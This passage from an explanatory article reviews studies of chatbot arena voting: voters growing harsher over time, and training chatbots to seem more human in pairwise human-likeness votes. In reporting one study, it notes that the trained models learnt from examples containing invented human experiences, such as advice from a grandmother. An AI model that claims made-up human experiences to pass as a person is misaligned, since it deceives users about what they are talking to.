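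The most obvious alternative explanation for the rise is that visitors asked harder questions. Chen and colleagues allowed for language, subject and seven measures of difficulty, and the rise hardly shrank. Even for easy English questions with a single answer, it was 1.30 points a month. They also checked for changes to the website and, using answer length as a sign, for developers quietly changing how they ran a fixed model. Neither accounted for the rise. However, the log does not include the prompts, so visitors may have learnt to ask awkward questions in ways that the seven measures miss.

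Individual voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 whose votes span at least a month. The trend therefore does not come only from a change in who votes, such as enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. The log identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office, but this seems unlikely to create a steady rise.

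Better chatbots elsewhere probably raised people's expectations, as Chen and colleagues suggest. A single encounter with a strong model did not make a visitor's next vote harsher, which fits with expectations rising gradually. The data cannot show whether visitors demanded more or just noticed more mistakes. Across the whole platform, the effects of better models and harsher voting nearly cancelled out. A typical model from August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles at the end of that period, compared with 19.4% at the start.

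Rising standards can also change models' ratings without changing their order. Suppose visitors pick a winner in 64% of battles between two fixed models, and the stronger one gets two thirds of those votes. Counting the remaining votes as half-wins, it scores 61%, a lead of 75 points. If visitors then reject both models more often, until only half of the battles have a winner, it scores 58% and its lead shrinks to 58 points. Neither model has changed, and the stronger one still gets two thirds of the votes that pick a winner.

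Platforms can correct for the drift by continuing to include some unchanged models. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from other models' battles and subtracted it from a given model's results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Human-or-machine tests might need a similar correction. A judge who meets one witness and says "human" or "machine" is relying on her own standard, like a visitor who rejects both answers, and that standard may also change as chatbots improve.

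### Which chatbot seems more human?

Some researchers have borrowed the arena's format but asked raters which chatbot seems more human. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used such votes to test a method of training chatbots to seem human. They first gave GPT-5 transcripts from the San Diego experiments and asked it which witness was the person and why. They condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements about how a witness writes, then kept the 16 that best separated people from machines in a second round of scoring.

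The statement with the most weight was that the witness "keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining". Typos and lower-case writing also counted towards "human". Slang, playful humour and niche cultural references counted against it, although the statements about them were originally included as signs of a person. One likely reason is that many of the machines in those transcripts had instructions to use slang, and used more of it than people do.

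Hasan and colleagues then had several models write conversations between a doctor and a patient, scored each conversation with the 16 statements, and trained other models to favour the higher-scoring ones. To test the result, 69 people played the doctor and talked to two chatbot patients at a time. They exchanged at least two turns with each and judged which seemed more human, choosing from "certainly", "likely" and "tie".

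| Chatbot | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after the training | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before the training | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% |

These shares come from 326 comparisons and include partial wins. A vote of "likely A" gives A three quarters of a win and B one quarter. Both versions of Qwen clearly beat GPT-4o-mini. The evidence that the training helped is weaker. Only 108 comparisons were between the trained and untrained versions, and the published ratings imply that the trained version would win about 55% of them, which could easily happen by chance.

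Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, found a much bigger effect. They had one model answer thousands of questions twice, once in a chatty, personal style and once formally. They then trained three small models to prefer the chatty answers. Voters compared single answers from the trained and original versions of each model. In 2,000 votes, they chose the trained version as more human 89.6% of the time for Llama 3, 89.5% for Qwen 2.5 and 79.6% for Mistral Nemo.

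The choice was often easy because many of the original models' replies included a statement that they came from a language model. The trained models had learnt from examples containing invented human experiences, such as getting advice from a grandmother. Most of the voters were high school students, generally not native speakers of English, and the questions came from the same process as the training data. The trained models also became worse at following exact instructions, and their scores on a standard test of this fell by 3 to 9 points.

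A chatbot can win nearly all of these votes and still rarely pass as human. A win rate of 89.6% corresponds to a lead of about 374 Elo points. If the original Llama were rated 1000 for seeming human, the trained version would be rated 1374. If ordinary people were rated 1900, the trained version would be taken for the human in fewer than one in twenty games against a person. If they were rated 1300, it would usually win. Votes between chatbots measure only the gap between chatbots, so neither study shows which case is closer to the truth. To find out, an experimenter has to add a human witness, as in the controlled experiments with live conversation.

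### Preferring the less human answer

The qualities that win these two kinds of vote can conflict. Brevity was the strongest sign of a person in *HAL*, and 22 of the 55 raters who explained their choices mentioned it. Voters in *RSI Arena*, who were choosing the better answer, usually picked the longer one. The conversations were different, and it is odder for a patient to lecture a doctor than for a chatbot to answer a question thoroughly. Still, a developer who trained a chatbot to win one kind of vote might well make it worse at winning the other.

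In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took questions from Reddit, Quora and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and paired real users' answers with answers from AI models. For each pair, 100 people said both which answer seemed more likely to be by a human and which they would rather like or endorse. When the AI had simply answered the question, its answer seemed less human in 93.3% of 134 comparisons, but people preferred it in 60.4%, so in more than half of the comparisons they preferred the answer that seemed less human.

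The 60.4% has a 95% interval from 52% to 68%, so the preference for AI is probably real but modest. Zhang and colleagues drew their human answers from four levels of popularity, from the least to the most upvoted, so an AI answer that beats a typical Reddit reply might still lose to the best one. Asking both questions on the same screen may also have affected the results, because someone who has just called one answer human may feel some pressure to favor the other. Asking the two questions of separate groups would remove that pressure.

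People's stated preferences also differed from what earns votes on the websites. When the researchers asked models to write answers that would be more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, the popular ones were more emotional and more memorably written, and answers with explicit reasoning got slightly fewer votes. Raters comparing two answers for a study read both carefully, while someone scrolling through a forum may upvote an answer just because it is funny.

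Zhang and colleagues also had a model rewrite AI answers to cut unnecessary explanations while keeping the facts and the opinion. The rewritten answers seemed more human than the real human answers in 31.1% of comparisons, up from 6.7% before the rewrite. People preferred the rewritten answers in 67.4% of comparisons. That increase is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the more human-sounding answers were less popular.
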